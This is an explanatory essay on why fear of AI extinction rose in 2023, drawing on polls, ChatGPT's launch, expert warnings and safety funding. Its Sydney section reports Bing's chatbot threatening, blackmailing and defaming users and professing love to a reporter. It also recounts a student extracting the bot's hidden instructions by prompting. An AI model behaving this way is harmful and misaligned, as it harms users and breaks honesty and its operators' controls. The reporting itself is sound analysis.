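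Some AI researchers also disputed the warnings. Oren Etzioni, a well-known AI researcher, surveyed others in the field and argued that his results refuted Bostrom's. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply in MIT Technology Review, accused Etzioni of ignoring the actual argument of Bostrom's book. The dispute would have looked to a newspaper reader like an unresolved quarrel about a remote possibility.

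### Timing, speed and form

Priming cannot explain why the surge came in 2023. The story of machines rebelling was a century old by then, and the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good had been about the same since 1987. The wave of warnings in 2014 and 2015 is close to a direct test. The public knew the same stories, a film about AI was in cinemas, and some of the most famous people in science and business issued the warnings, but the effect was much smaller than in 2023.

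Earlier warnings about AI may have primed the public to respond more strongly to later ones. Newspapers mentioned loss of control of AI more often in the 2010s than in the 1980s, and worry about AI's threat to human existence had risen by January 2023. This could help explain why the later wave was larger, but a build-up over decades would not by itself make searches jump within a few weeks.

Priming more convincingly explains the speed of the attention, because a warning that needs little explanation can spread quickly. It may also help explain why the warnings used nuclear comparisons. Journalists compared Turing's computer with the atom bomb, Musk compared AI with nuclear weapons, and the extinction statement listed the risk from AI alongside nuclear war.

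Fiction may have made extinction easy to imagine, but the public put other AI problems first. In 2018 the Center for the Governance of AI asked Americans about 13 problems that governments and companies might need to manage. They gave the highest priority to surveillance, fake content, cyberattacks and data privacy. AI Impacts notes that problems closer to the concerns of the AI safety community, such as giving AI the right values and preventing critical failures, ranked lower.

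Fiction could also make the warnings easier to dismiss. The tabloid joke about "Terminator studies" did this, and so did *Malevolent superintelligence?*, a column in the London business newspaper City A.M. about Bostrom's example of a machine that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. The columnist called the example "very early science fiction" and traced it to *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a poem from 1797. The column also said Bostrom believed that intelligent machines would be hostile. But the machine in his example is not hostile to anyone; people get in the way of its goal. Hawking had tried to correct the same misunderstanding by saying that the real risk was competence, not malice.

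A reference to *The Terminator* could make a warning about AI vivid or ridiculous. The effect probably depended on how plausible the audience found intelligent machines, and most people found them more plausible once they could talk to one.

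## The experience of using a capable chatbot

The simplest explanation for why catastrophic AI risk gained attention in 2023 is that people tried ChatGPT and drew their own conclusions. Stories about rebellious machines had been around for a century, but ChatGPT came out shortly before attention rose.

Most of the technology in ChatGPT was not new. For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people who made it. Jan Leike pointed out that the same basic models had been available to software developers for almost a year, and John Schulman thought that ChatGPT's raw abilities on standard tests were not much different from those of earlier models. OpenAI had added conversations to the training data, so a user who got a poor answer could explain what was wrong with it. The company also put ChatGPT on a free web page, whereas it had offered GPT-3 in 2020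 mainly to developers.

OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to become so popular. Leike admitted that the team did not understand why it had spread so quickly, and Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at the company, suggested that people who work with these models every day forget how surprising they are to everyone else. The developers had watched the models improve gradually over several years, while most of the public saw that progress all at once.

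Many Americans were already used to talking to machines. In a January 2023 Monmouth University poll, 46 percent said they used voice recognition, such as Siri or Alexa, at least once a week. But people mostly gave those assistants short commands, while ChatGPT could write an essay on whatever subject its user chose.

### From a good answer to an old warning

In this explanation, someone with no technical training asks the chatbot about a subject they know well and gets a fluent, mostly sensible answer. They can see without an expert's help that AI is better than they thought, and they reason that much stronger machines may be closer than they had assumed. Warnings about such machines used to seem like a concern for the distant future and now seem timely, even though the person has learned no new argument about the danger.

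In *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who testified alongside Altman, recalls that many people thought ChatGPT or a larger version of it would soon lead to an AI that could do anything a human can. Marcus thought they were wrong, so this recollection at least doesn't come from someone who wanted to believe the prediction.

Polling gives less support to the step about timing. The Americans whom the Center for the Governance of AI surveyed in 2018 already expected such machines so soon that they had little room to move their forecasts earlier. AI researchers had much more room because their forecasts were decades later. The chain therefore fits the experts better than the public, although the public's answers may have been idle guesses, and a chatbot may have turned some of them into real beliefs.

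The chain also does not explain why people impressed by ChatGPT would think of extinction. In Monmouth's January poll, 89 percent thought students were at least somewhat likely to use such programs to cheat, and 78 percent thought news articles written by AI would be a bad thing. The pollsters chose those subjects, so the answers do not show what people would have mentioned unprompted. Early news coverage included similar concerns, though. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and fierce critic of the extinction warnings, recalls in Techdirt's *2023* that the first articles about generative AI were largely about copyright and student essays.

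### Many had heard of it, few had tried it

Using chatbots could have spread alarm in two ways. Millions of people could have tried one and become worried on their own, or a much smaller number of journalists, scientists and officials could have done so and then told everyone else. Surveys can help distinguish these explanations because we would expect different groups of people to be concerned under each.

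Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT* (2023) is based on a survey of 10,701 American adults between 13 and 19 March, the week OpenAI released GPT-4. Fifty-eight percent had heard of ChatGPT, including 18 percent who had heard a lot about it. Only 14 percent had used it, even though ChatGPT had passed 100 million monthly users worldwide within two months of its launch, a record for a web application.

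Two weeks after that survey, 46 percent of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that AI would end the human race. Even if everyone who had used ChatGPT was among them, about 70 percent of the concerned (32 of the 46 points) had never used it. The real proportion must be higher, because some users were surely not concerned. The two polls drew on different samples, and a few more people will have tried the chatbot in between, but neither problem is large enough to change the result.

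Users' reactions were also mixed. Thirty-five percent told Pew that ChatGPT had been extremely or very useful, 39 percent said somewhat useful, and 27 percent said not very or not at all useful. This is only indirect evidence about awe, since a person can be amazed by something useless, but it makes it harder to believe that nearly everyone who tried the chatbot came away with a new view of the future.

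Awareness of ChatGPT also varied widely by education. About 79 percent of people with a postgraduate degree had heard of it, compared with 41 percent of those with a high school education or less. Monmouth had found in 2015 that people without a college education were the most worried about AI's threat to human existence, so the group that had been most worried was later the least likely to have heard of ChatGPT. Journalists, academics and senior officials mostly belong to the educated minority who heard of it early.

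A large part of the public first encountered ChatGPT in the news rather than by using it. Pedersen (2024), in *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch*, studied articles that mentioned ChatGPT in the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail* and in *The Economist* up to 20 May 2023. Of 55 that also touched on education, 27 emphasized how much the technology could do, 18 job losses, and 19 vulnerability, fear and existential risk. The last category is broad, and the count does not show how many of those 19 articles discussed extinction. But readers of these publications could learn on the same day what ChatGPT could do and why some people feared it, without ever using it.

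Some influential people became worried through using the models. Hinton and Bengio both changed their views partly in response to new models. Nathan Labenz, who had tested an OpenAI model for dangerous flaws, described his reaction to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism. Labenz found the technology incredible and sympathised with developers who wanted to keep going, but thought the means of controlling it were nowhere near ready.

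Officials seem to have reacted more slowly. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, calls the release of ChatGPT a watershed and describes many members of the public as "awed" by it. It also reports that in a policy paper of March 2023, four months after the release, the British government still considered it premature to regulate large language models specifically. The Conservative MP Damian Collins cited the pause letter when he argued in the House of Commons for a tougher approach.

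### Whether users worried more

If using a chatbot caused alarm, people who had used one should have become more worried than people who had not. The closest thing to a test in 2023 comes from two Pew Research Center surveys. The share of people who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023. Alec Tyson, a Pew researcher, told TechNewsWorld that the increase was "a notable shift".

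Pew divided these people by how much they had heard about AI, which is a rough proxy for whether they had used it. According to results reproduced by OODA Loop, a technology news site, the concerned share rose from 31 to 47 percent among people who had heard a lot and from 39 to 58 percent among people who had heard only a little. The group that had heard less was more concerned to begin with, and the gap widened slightly.

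The comparison is imperfect because the people in each group changed. The group that had heard a lot about AI grew over the same period, presumably by gaining people from the more worried group below it. These newcomers may account for some of the increase in worry among the best informed. If so, the people who had followed AI most closely since December changed their views even less than it appears from the figures.

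The number of users also counts against mass use as the main cause. *Most Americans haven't used ChatGPT* (Pew Research Center, 2023) still described the public that August. If one adult in five had tried it by then, 70 percent of those users would have had to become mostly concerned about AI to raise the national share by 14 points on their own. But if users had started out like everyone else, 38 percent of them were already mostly concerned, so the increase would have fallen short of 14 points even if the other 62 percent had all switched.

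The Pew question is about daily life and does not mention catastrophe, so the increase may reflect worries about privacy, fraud or schoolwork. People's fears for their own jobs probably explain little of it, since in a separate Pew survey of 5,057 adults, described by TechNewsWorld, 63 percent of those who had heard of ChatGPT thought chatbots would have a minor effect or no effect on their job.

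The results by age suggest that the heaviest users were the least concerned. In March, 31 percent of adults under 30 who had heard of ChatGPT had used it for entertainment, compared with 4 percent of those aged 65 and over. In August, 42 percent of the younger group and 61 percent of the older group were mostly concerned about AI in daily life. However, the two groups differ in many other ways that could explain this gap, and in YouGov's April poll about extinction, young people worried more.

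These comparisons can't show whether using a chatbot makes people more or less worried about AI, because people who like new technology are more likely to try one. Users could be less worried than non-users and still be more worried than they were before. To measure the effect, researchers would need to survey the same people before and after they first used a chatbot, or give access to some people at random.

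The years since 2023 provide a cruder but much larger test of whether using chatbots makes people fear for humanity. By 2026 chatbots had gone from something that one American in seven had tried to an everyday tool, and they were far more capable than the ChatGPT of 2022. Yet in YouGov's surveys, concern about extinction from AI was about the same in spring 2026 as in April 2023. Better models may have alarmed people while familiarity reassured them, but these figures show little sign of a strong and lasting effect of use on fear.

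### Sydney

Microsoft's chatbot reached far fewer people than ChatGPT but gave the press a much stranger story. Microsoft presented it on 7 February 2023 at an invitation-only event at its headquarters near Seattle, and people who wanted to try it had to join a waiting list. Microsoft's share price soared and Google hurried to announce its own chatbot, according to The Day's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*.

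Sydney was Microsoft's internal code name for the chatbot. The company had tested a prototype in India, and Fortune (2023) reported that Sydney had unsettled some users months before the launch. Microsoft instructed the finished product not to reveal the name, but on 9 February Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student from Germany, posted on Twitter what appeared to be its full list of instructions, which he had obtained by prompting it.

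Five days later von Hagen asked the chatbot for its opinion of him. The chatbot, which could search the web, correctly listed some of his personal details, called him a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality" and ended its reply with a smiley face. In another message to him, quoted in *AI #1* (Mowshowitz, 2023), it wrote that its rules were "more important than not harming you".

Other testers had similar experiences. TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* describes how the philosopher Seth Lazar recorded his screen as the chatbot threatened to blackmail, hack and ruin him and then deleted the threat. The chatbot falsely told a journalist at The Verge, a technology site, that it had spied on Microsoft's employees through their webcams. When an Associated Press reporter asked about its past mistakes, it compared the reporter to Hitler,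 Pol Pot and Stalin and claimed to have evidence linking the reporter to a murder in the 1990s. It also criticized the reporter's teeth, according to the agency's account, which NBC DFW published as *Bing's AI Chatbot Has Insulted People's Looks and Compared Them to Hitler*.

*A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) recounts the conversation that became famous, which took place on the evening of 14 February. The *New York Times* also printed the transcript. The conversation began politely. When Roose asked whether the chatbot wanted to change any of its rules, it said that it did not and that it trusted the people who had made them.

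Roose then brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea that everyone has a "shadow self" where they hide their darkest wishes. The chatbot first answered that it might not have one. Roose encouraged it to imagine one anyway and to be as unfiltered as possible. It replied with a long list of desires, including to be free, powerful and alive. Later he asked what it would do to satisfy this shadow self if it could take any action, and its answer included making a deadly virus and stealing nuclear codes. A safety filter deleted that message almost immediately.

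After about an hour, the chatbot told Roose that its name was Sydney and that it loved him. He replied that he was happily married, and it insisted that he was not. Roose tried several times to change the subject. When he asked for help buying a garden rake, it gave him advice and links before returning to the subject of love. He slept badly afterwards. His article about the conversation appeared on 16 February, and his newspaper put the story on its front page.

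The next day, Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns, each a question and its answer, and each user to 50 turns a day. It explained that only about 1 percent of conversations had run to 50 or more messages. Many users wanted the long conversations back, and within days Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per conversation and 60 chats a day. It also began offering a choice between precise, balanced and creative answers, and later relaxed the limits much further.

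### Why it wrote such things

Microsoft's explanation was that long conversations confused the model. *The new Bing & Edge*, the company's review of the first week of testing, said that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the model lose track of what it was answering, and that it sometimes copied the tone of the person it was talking to. Microsoft thought most people would never see this. It also reported that 71 percent of ratings for the AI's answers were positive.

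An Associated Press reporter, however, got defensive replies from Microsoft's chatbot after only a handful of questions. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, called it "disingenuous" to treat the problem as one of tone when the chatbot was defaming people and leaving some disturbed. He thought OpenAI had done a decent job of filtering ChatGPT's worst answers and could not understand why Microsoft had removed those protections. On this view, Microsoft had carelessly released the product too early.

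Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that he did not know why the chatbot had declared its love. He suspected that the length and range of the conversation had contributed, and described the process as leading a model further and further from reality. Roose wondered whether the model might have drawn on science fiction stories in its training data about machines seducing people, or whether his questions about dark fantasies might have made dark answers more likely.

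The transcript fits Roose's second idea well. The chatbot said it was content with its rules until Roose asked it to imagine a part of itself that was not. *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023) compares such a system to an improv actor, who accepts whatever a partner proposes and builds on it. A model trained to continue text will continue a sinister scene if someone sets one up. This explanation fits the love story less well, since Roose had not asked for it and repeatedly tried to stop it.

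Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, drew a more worrying conclusion from much the same facts. He told *TIME* that developers do not write a language model's behaviour line by line, and that training it to be polite only puts a friendly mask on something they do not understand. He called Sydney a "warning shot". He was concerned that its makers had neither intended nor foreseen its threats, and that a more capable system with the same problem could do real damage. He did not claim that Sydney wanted anything, and he thought words like "evil" made little sense for such a system.

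Leahy and the sceptics disagree mainly about what the failure implies for later systems. Someone who sees an improvised performance can dismiss the threats as fiction, since the chatbot could only produce words. But the company could not prevent that performance, and anyone who sees this as a failure of control will find it just as troubling even if the performance was meaningless.

### What Sydney changed

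Sydney cannot explain the best-known increase in public worry, because Monmouth recorded it before Microsoft announced the new Bing. Searches surged only in the spring, so the February headlines alone did not cause the surge. YouGov first asked about extinction seven weeks after the episode, too late to measure any change in opinion.

The waiting list also meant that almost nobody experienced Sydney directly. A few testers published what had happened to them, and nearly everyone else learned of it through journalists. Scott, quoted in Techdirt, later called Roose's article one of the most-read stories in the history of the *New York Times*. Weiss-Blatt considers the article the turning point of the year, after which news outlets competed to publish more frightening claims, though this judgement rests on a selection of headlines rather than a count of articles.

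Sydney gave people who wanted to warn about AI a much better example than they had before. Earlier illustrations of the alignment problem, such as the racing game, were toys. Sydney was a product of one of the largest companies in the world, and it had threatened named people in plain English. "Now it's part of a consumer product, more people are noticing," von Hagen told *TIME*. He added that many had thought the people who gave earlier warnings had read too much science fiction. Stuart Russell was still using Roose's conversation as an example when he testified to the US Senate in July.

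Roose is the clearest case of someone who changed his mind. He had tested half a dozen advanced chatbots, understood roughly how they worked, and had rolled his eyes in 2022 when Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, claimed that one of its models was sentient. After the conversation he still did not think Sydney was sentient, but he no longer believed that factual errors were the main problem with these systems. He now worried that they would learn to persuade people to do harmful things, and might eventually be able to do dangerous things themselves. Within days he discussed the conversation on a podcast from The Ringer (2023), whose host was convinced that AI would be one of the most important stories of the decade.

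Both reactions concerned the importance and dangers of AI in general, and neither Roose's article nor the podcast's introduction predicted human extinction. Leahy told *TIME* that such systems would become "existentially dangerous", but he had been working on the problem before Sydney appeared. The episode seems to have persuaded some journalists that AI safety was a serious subject, which would have made them more receptive to the pause letter six weeks later.

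Even direct contact with Sydney did not always have that effect. Lazar, whom it had threatened to ruin, and Narayanan, who had criticised Microsoft for releasing it, co-wrote the sceptical reply to the extinction statement in May with a third person. They had seen the same failure as Leahy but took it as a reason to worry about the companies already selling AI.

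## Warnings from prominent scientists

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists most responsible for the technology behind chatbots, both concluded during 2023 that AI could threaten human survival. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun, who did not reach that conclusion, and journalists often call the three the "godfathers" of AI. A common explanation for the surge of attention is that people found warnings from scientists of this standing much harder to dismiss than earlier warnings.

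### Two changes of mind and a dissent

Hinton had long thought that computer models were less powerful than the human brain. Large language models changed his mind, Brown reported, because they seemed to contain about a thousand times as much knowledge as a person despite having far fewer connections than a brain. Many copies of a digital model, running on different machines, can also share what each one learns, whereas a person who understands quantum mechanics can only teach it to others slowly.

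In March 2023, before Hinton left Google, CBS News asked him how likely AI was to wipe out humanity. He answered, "It's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. By early May he was much blunter. "I have suddenly switched my views," he said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), and he predicted that AI would become much more intelligent than people. He also told the *New York Times* that he regretted his work and consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it, according to Newser's summary of the interview. He gave his age, 75, as one reason for leaving Google, and he did not think the company had done anything wrong.

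In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio describes a slower change. He had read Stuart Russell's 2019 book on keeping control of AI before the book was published, and had understood its argument. But human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, so he carried on with his research. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, he looked for failures and found some. Within a month or two, its command of language impressed him more than its mistakes did. GPT-4 then showed progress in deliberate reasoning, the ability he had been trying to add to neural networks.

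Bengio thought OpenAI had probably achieved this mainly through more computing power, longer training and more or better data, without any fundamentally new design. He had also spent over two years on a method that might supply some of the missing reasoning ability. He therefore cut his forecast for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. He signed the pause letter, read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

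TIME reported that Bengio had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT and needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. On 31 May, a BBC headline said he felt "lost" over his life's work, which he denies saying. He had told the BBC that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built their careers on the idea that AI would do good. The stronger version spread anyway. *Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks*, an item in an AI newsletter, said he regretted his life's work, and Alexander (2026) repeated the claim three years later in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*.

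LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, saw the same progress but was not persuaded. He has argued that language models lack abilities such as planning and an understanding of the physical world, and that intelligence alone would not make a machine want to dominate people. The first argument resembles what Bengio believed until 2023, so they disagree partly about how much is still missing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, including 10 to 20 percent from Hinton, 20 percent from Bengio, and less than 0.01 percent from LeCun. People who give such estimates don't all mean the same outcome, but that can hardly explain a gap of more than a thousandfold.

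### Why such a warning can persuade

Listeners who cannot judge a technical argument can still ask why the speaker is making it. Hinton and Bengio understood the technology, and Hinton had a record of being right when others were wrong. Joshua Rothman, an editor at the *New Yorker*, said in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* that Hinton had kept working on neural networks when nobody thought they would succeed.

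Hinton's reversal also gave listeners more information than a repeated warning would have, because it suggested that something had changed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, by contrast, had warned about superhuman AI for two decades and would almost certainly have done so again in 2023, whatever the new models were like.

People who speak against their own interests are also easier to believe. Bengio wrote that most people want to see themselves as good and find it painful to think that their work may prove destructive. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he said he would really like to be convinced there was no need to worry. Someone who casts doubt on their own life's work is probably sincere, though they may still be wrong.

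Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much a speaker's motives can matter. It is simplest to write it with odds:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not)

In an example with invented numbers, a listener initially thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI is a serious danger, or odds of 1 to 19. Suppose a scientist would have a 60 percent chance of issuing a warning if the danger were real and a 10 percent chance if it were not. A warning is six times as likely if the danger is real, so hearing one raises the odds to 6 to 19 and the listener's estimate to 6 ÷ (6 + 19), or 24 percent.

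Now suppose the same warning comes from someone who sells AI and may profit from making it sound powerful. There is a 60 percent chance that this person would give the warning if the danger were real and a 40 percent chance if it were not, so the warning is only 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real. The listener's odds that the danger is real rise to 1.5 to 19, a probability of about 7 percent.

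A second scientist's warning would add as much evidence as the first only if the two had reached their conclusions independently. In that case, another factor of six would raise the odds to 36 to 19, or about 65 percent. But Hinton and Bengio had worked in the same field and were reacting to the same models, and Bengio cites a talk by Hinton for part of his argument. After Hinton's warning, Bengio was fairly likely to issue one too, whether or not the danger was real. If a real danger made Bengio's warning only 1.5 times as likely, the odds become 9 to 19, or about 32 percent.

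A listener should also take dissent into account. If LeCun is twice as likely to dismiss the danger when it isn't real as when it is, his dismissal lowers the odds to 9 to 38, a probability of about 19 percent. A listener who has heard only Hinton and Bengio will therefore be more worried than one who has heard all three.

### Signs that the names mattered

Shortly after the extinction statement, the AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote in *Existential Risk?* (Ng, 2023) that he did not understand how AI could lead to human extinction. He still felt obliged to keep an open mind because he had high regard for some of the people who were worried, and he arranged to talk to several people about it. The new wave of warnings seemed to him similar to those from Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking about a decade earlier, except that it was more intense and had "buy-in from prominent scientists".

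The organisers of the extinction statement seem to have relied on this effect. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that they first shared it with a few high-profile experts, including Hinton, and that it then reached employees of the major AI laboratories. The Center for AI Safety put Hinton and Bengio at the top of the published list. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told Roose that many people in the field had voiced such worries only in private. Famous signatures may have made it easier for them to sign.

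Officials also sought out the scientists. Bengio testified before the US Senate in July 2023, and after the Bletchley summit he led an international scientific report on AI risks that the British government commissioned. These invitations show that politicians found him credible, but they don't establish whether he changed their decisions.

The best test of whether the speaker matters would be an experiment in which people read the same warning from different speakers, but studies of AI warnings have mostly compared messages. *Paper Summary* describes a study in which groups of 50 Americans or Dutch people estimated the likelihood of extinction from AI before and after seeing a media item. The share who raised their estimate ranged from 26 to 64 percent, depending on the item. Presentation matters, then, but the differences between items could come from the content as easily as from the speaker.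 Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed 10,800 people headlines about catastrophe, immediate harms or benefits. The participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential risk.

There is also some reason to doubt that the public defers to AI scientists. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* reports that Americans view AI scientists more negatively than they view scientists in general, and that this did not improve between 2024 and 2025. The distrust might have helped Hinton because he was criticising his own field, but that is speculation. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising them, behind subjects such as jobs and children.

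### The researchers without famous names

AI Impacts had asked less famous researchers about catastrophe well before Hinton's resignation. Its survey of 738 people who had published at leading AI conferences ran from June to August 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported that 48 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction. The median estimate was 5 percent, and a quarter of respondents put the chance at zero.

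The announcement seems to have attracted little notice. Most of the 52 links that other websites registered on its page come from copies of a few Vox articles, though this is a crude measure because many news sites never register such links. By contrast, Hinton's resignation was international news within days. This suggests that the prominence of the people giving a warning mattered more than how many there were.

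The comparison is less fair than it looks, because the survey came out before ChatGPT, while Hinton resigned after GPT-4. A larger AI Impacts survey with the same median of 5 percent did make headlines in January 2024, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes. Even before the chatbots, fame was not always necessary to get attention. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the first survey in the series, from 2016, was the 16th most discussed research paper in the world in 2017.

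The surveys also show how far other researchers shared Hinton's and Bengio's change of view. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares answers from 2016, 2022 and October 2023, when 2,778 people took part. The forecasts in the table are for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Survey | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Year with a 50% chance of such machines | Want society to prioritise AI safety research more |
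|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5% | 2061 | 49% |
| 2022 | 5% | 2060 | 68% |
| 2023 | 5% | 2047 | 70% |

Between 2022 and 2023, researchers brought their forecast forward by 13 years, much as Bengio had done. But the share who gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 48 to 38 percent, and the mean estimate fell from 14 to 9 percent. Support for safety research had grown mainly before 2022, so the famous warnings cannot explain most of that increase. In 2023, 55 percent of those asked thought people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

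Researchers may have become more worried since then. Alexander reports that over half of 1,580 researchers in the 2024 survey gave at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. In 2023 the figure was between 41 and 51 percent, depending on the wording. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, 35 percent preferred slower progress, though the two surveys asked different questions.

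### Eminence is not foresight

Researchers who are good at building neural networks may still be bad at predicting how those networks will affect the world. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this about their own respondents, who are experts in AI research, not forecasting. They cite a 2022 study that asked both AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3 percent among the AI experts and 0.38 percent among the superforecasters. Neither group had a record of predicting anything like this, so the gap does not show which was right.

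Survey respondents who had barely thought about the effects of machines smarter than people gave the same median estimate, 5 percent, as everyone else. Only 15 percent of those invited had answered, but AI Impacts uses this result to argue that worried researchers did not distort the survey. That is a good argument, but the result also suggests that many of the answers were guesses.

People can still mistake an expert's estimate for a measurement. Shendruk (2026) objected to this in *Stop trusting the extinction math* when a researcher at Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone at over 10 percent. Better-known researchers soon backed the warning, as Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Hinton's estimate has also become a reference point. The Conversation used it to introduce a discussion in which three of five experts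 said that AI was not an existential risk.

Critics also complain that the press overlooked the dissenters. Roose's article about the extinction statement mentions LeCun's missing signature in brackets and summarises the sceptics' case in a short paragraph without naming any of them. By contrast, Ng's letter names the computer scientist Chris Manning, who thought that a "large, quiet majority" of the field did not share these fears, and Emily Bender, who saw them as a distraction from harms such as discrimination and surveillance. Some outlets did give critics prominence, including Popular Science, in *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. But a scientist who changes his mind makes a better story than one who doesn't, so readers probably heard more about Hinton and Bengio than about colleagues who remained calm.

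People with a strong interest in the subject can be far more worried than the typical AI researcher. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a median estimate of about 50 percent for extinction or severe loss of human power. The median among AI researchers was 5 percent on a very similar question in 2023. Warnings from prominent scientists are only one possible reason for the difference, because the audience had chosen to attend and AI had advanced a lot since 2023.

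### Reacting to the same models

Hinton and Bengio were responding to the new models, so their warnings and the chatbots are part of the same explanation. The models prompted Bengio's warnings, and he and Hinton then drew more attention to the risk.

The effect of these warnings is hard to find in the polls. In YouGov's surveys, Americans were no more concerned about extinction from AI in November than they had been in April, before Hinton resigned. Bengio had signed the pause letter before the April poll, but he was one of more than a thousand signatories. Hinton's warning may have caused a brief rise in concern that the polls missed, but it did not leave the public noticeably more afraid. The warnings more clearly affected people in the field, such as Ng, who took the idea of extinction seriously enough to investigate it even though the chatbots had not made him worry about it.

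## A decade of groundwork by the AI safety community

Hinton and Bengio both signed the extinction statement, and Bengio also signed the pause letter. Nonprofits from the AI safety community organised both documents. By 2022 that community had its own arguments, donors and research centres, and friends inside the AI companies. One explanation for what happened in 2023 is that this groundwork turned a sudden interest in chatbots into attention to the risk of extinction. A harsher version of this explanation is that rich donors manufactured the alarm.

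### What the community had built by 2022

The groundwork began with arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky cofounded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in Berkeley, and created LessWrong, a blog where people discussed reasoning and AI. Yudkowsky's readers and Bostrom's shared a vocabulary that included "alignment", "existential risk" and "P(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) reports that after ChatGPT, asking people for their P(doom) became almost common in Silicon Valley and sometimes happened elsewhere.

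Most AI researchers avoided the subject. David Krueger, now a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, entered the field after 2012 hoping that experts had good reasons not to worry about extinction. He told Canada's parliament that almost nobody was thinking about it, and that for most of his career the topic was taboo and researchers feared it would damage their prospects.

The Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico in 2015 that brought leading AI researchers together to discuss safety. According to Longterm Wiki, people sometimes call it the birthplace of AI alignment as a field. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever, who both helped found OpenAI later that year, signed an open letter on AI safety there. Landau-Taylor (2025) calls this letter the first of several similar ones in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*. By 2023 the institute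 had eight years of experience writing such letters and getting famous people to sign them.

The community also had personal ties to senior scientists. Krueger had studied under Bengio. Stuart Russell ran a research centre that the community's donors supported, and Bengio described Russell's book as a turning point in his awareness of existential risk.

Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker close to effective altruism and funded mainly by Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The table lists grants described in Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

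| Date | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | OpenAI, then a nonprofit, for safety work | $30 million |
| Before its 2019 launch | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University | $55 million |
| 2021 | The same think tank | $42 million |
| 2022 | First fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service | Nearly $3 million |
| Late 2022 | Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million |
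| April 2023 | RAND, a think tank, for research on risks from advanced AI | $5.5 million |
| May 2023 | RAND, for research on biological threats | $10 million |

The grants made before 2023 add up to about $135 million, but the full total was larger. Landau-Taylor puts Open Philanthropy's spending on AI research and regulation in the hundreds of millions. The Future of Life Institute had other donors, including Musk and Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Brownell (2023), in *Doom, Inc*, also names Open Philanthropy as a significant donor. The institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, replied that the institute had received nothing from Open Philanthropy since 2020 and was not affiliated with effective altruism.

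The AI safety community was small. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023) reports that by November 2023, about 200 people working on 63 projects were using the center's free computing cluster for safety research. About 100 people took its online course that year, and roughly 300 researchers came to each of two social events on safety at major AI conferences. These figures date from after the surge in attention, so they probably include some newcomers.

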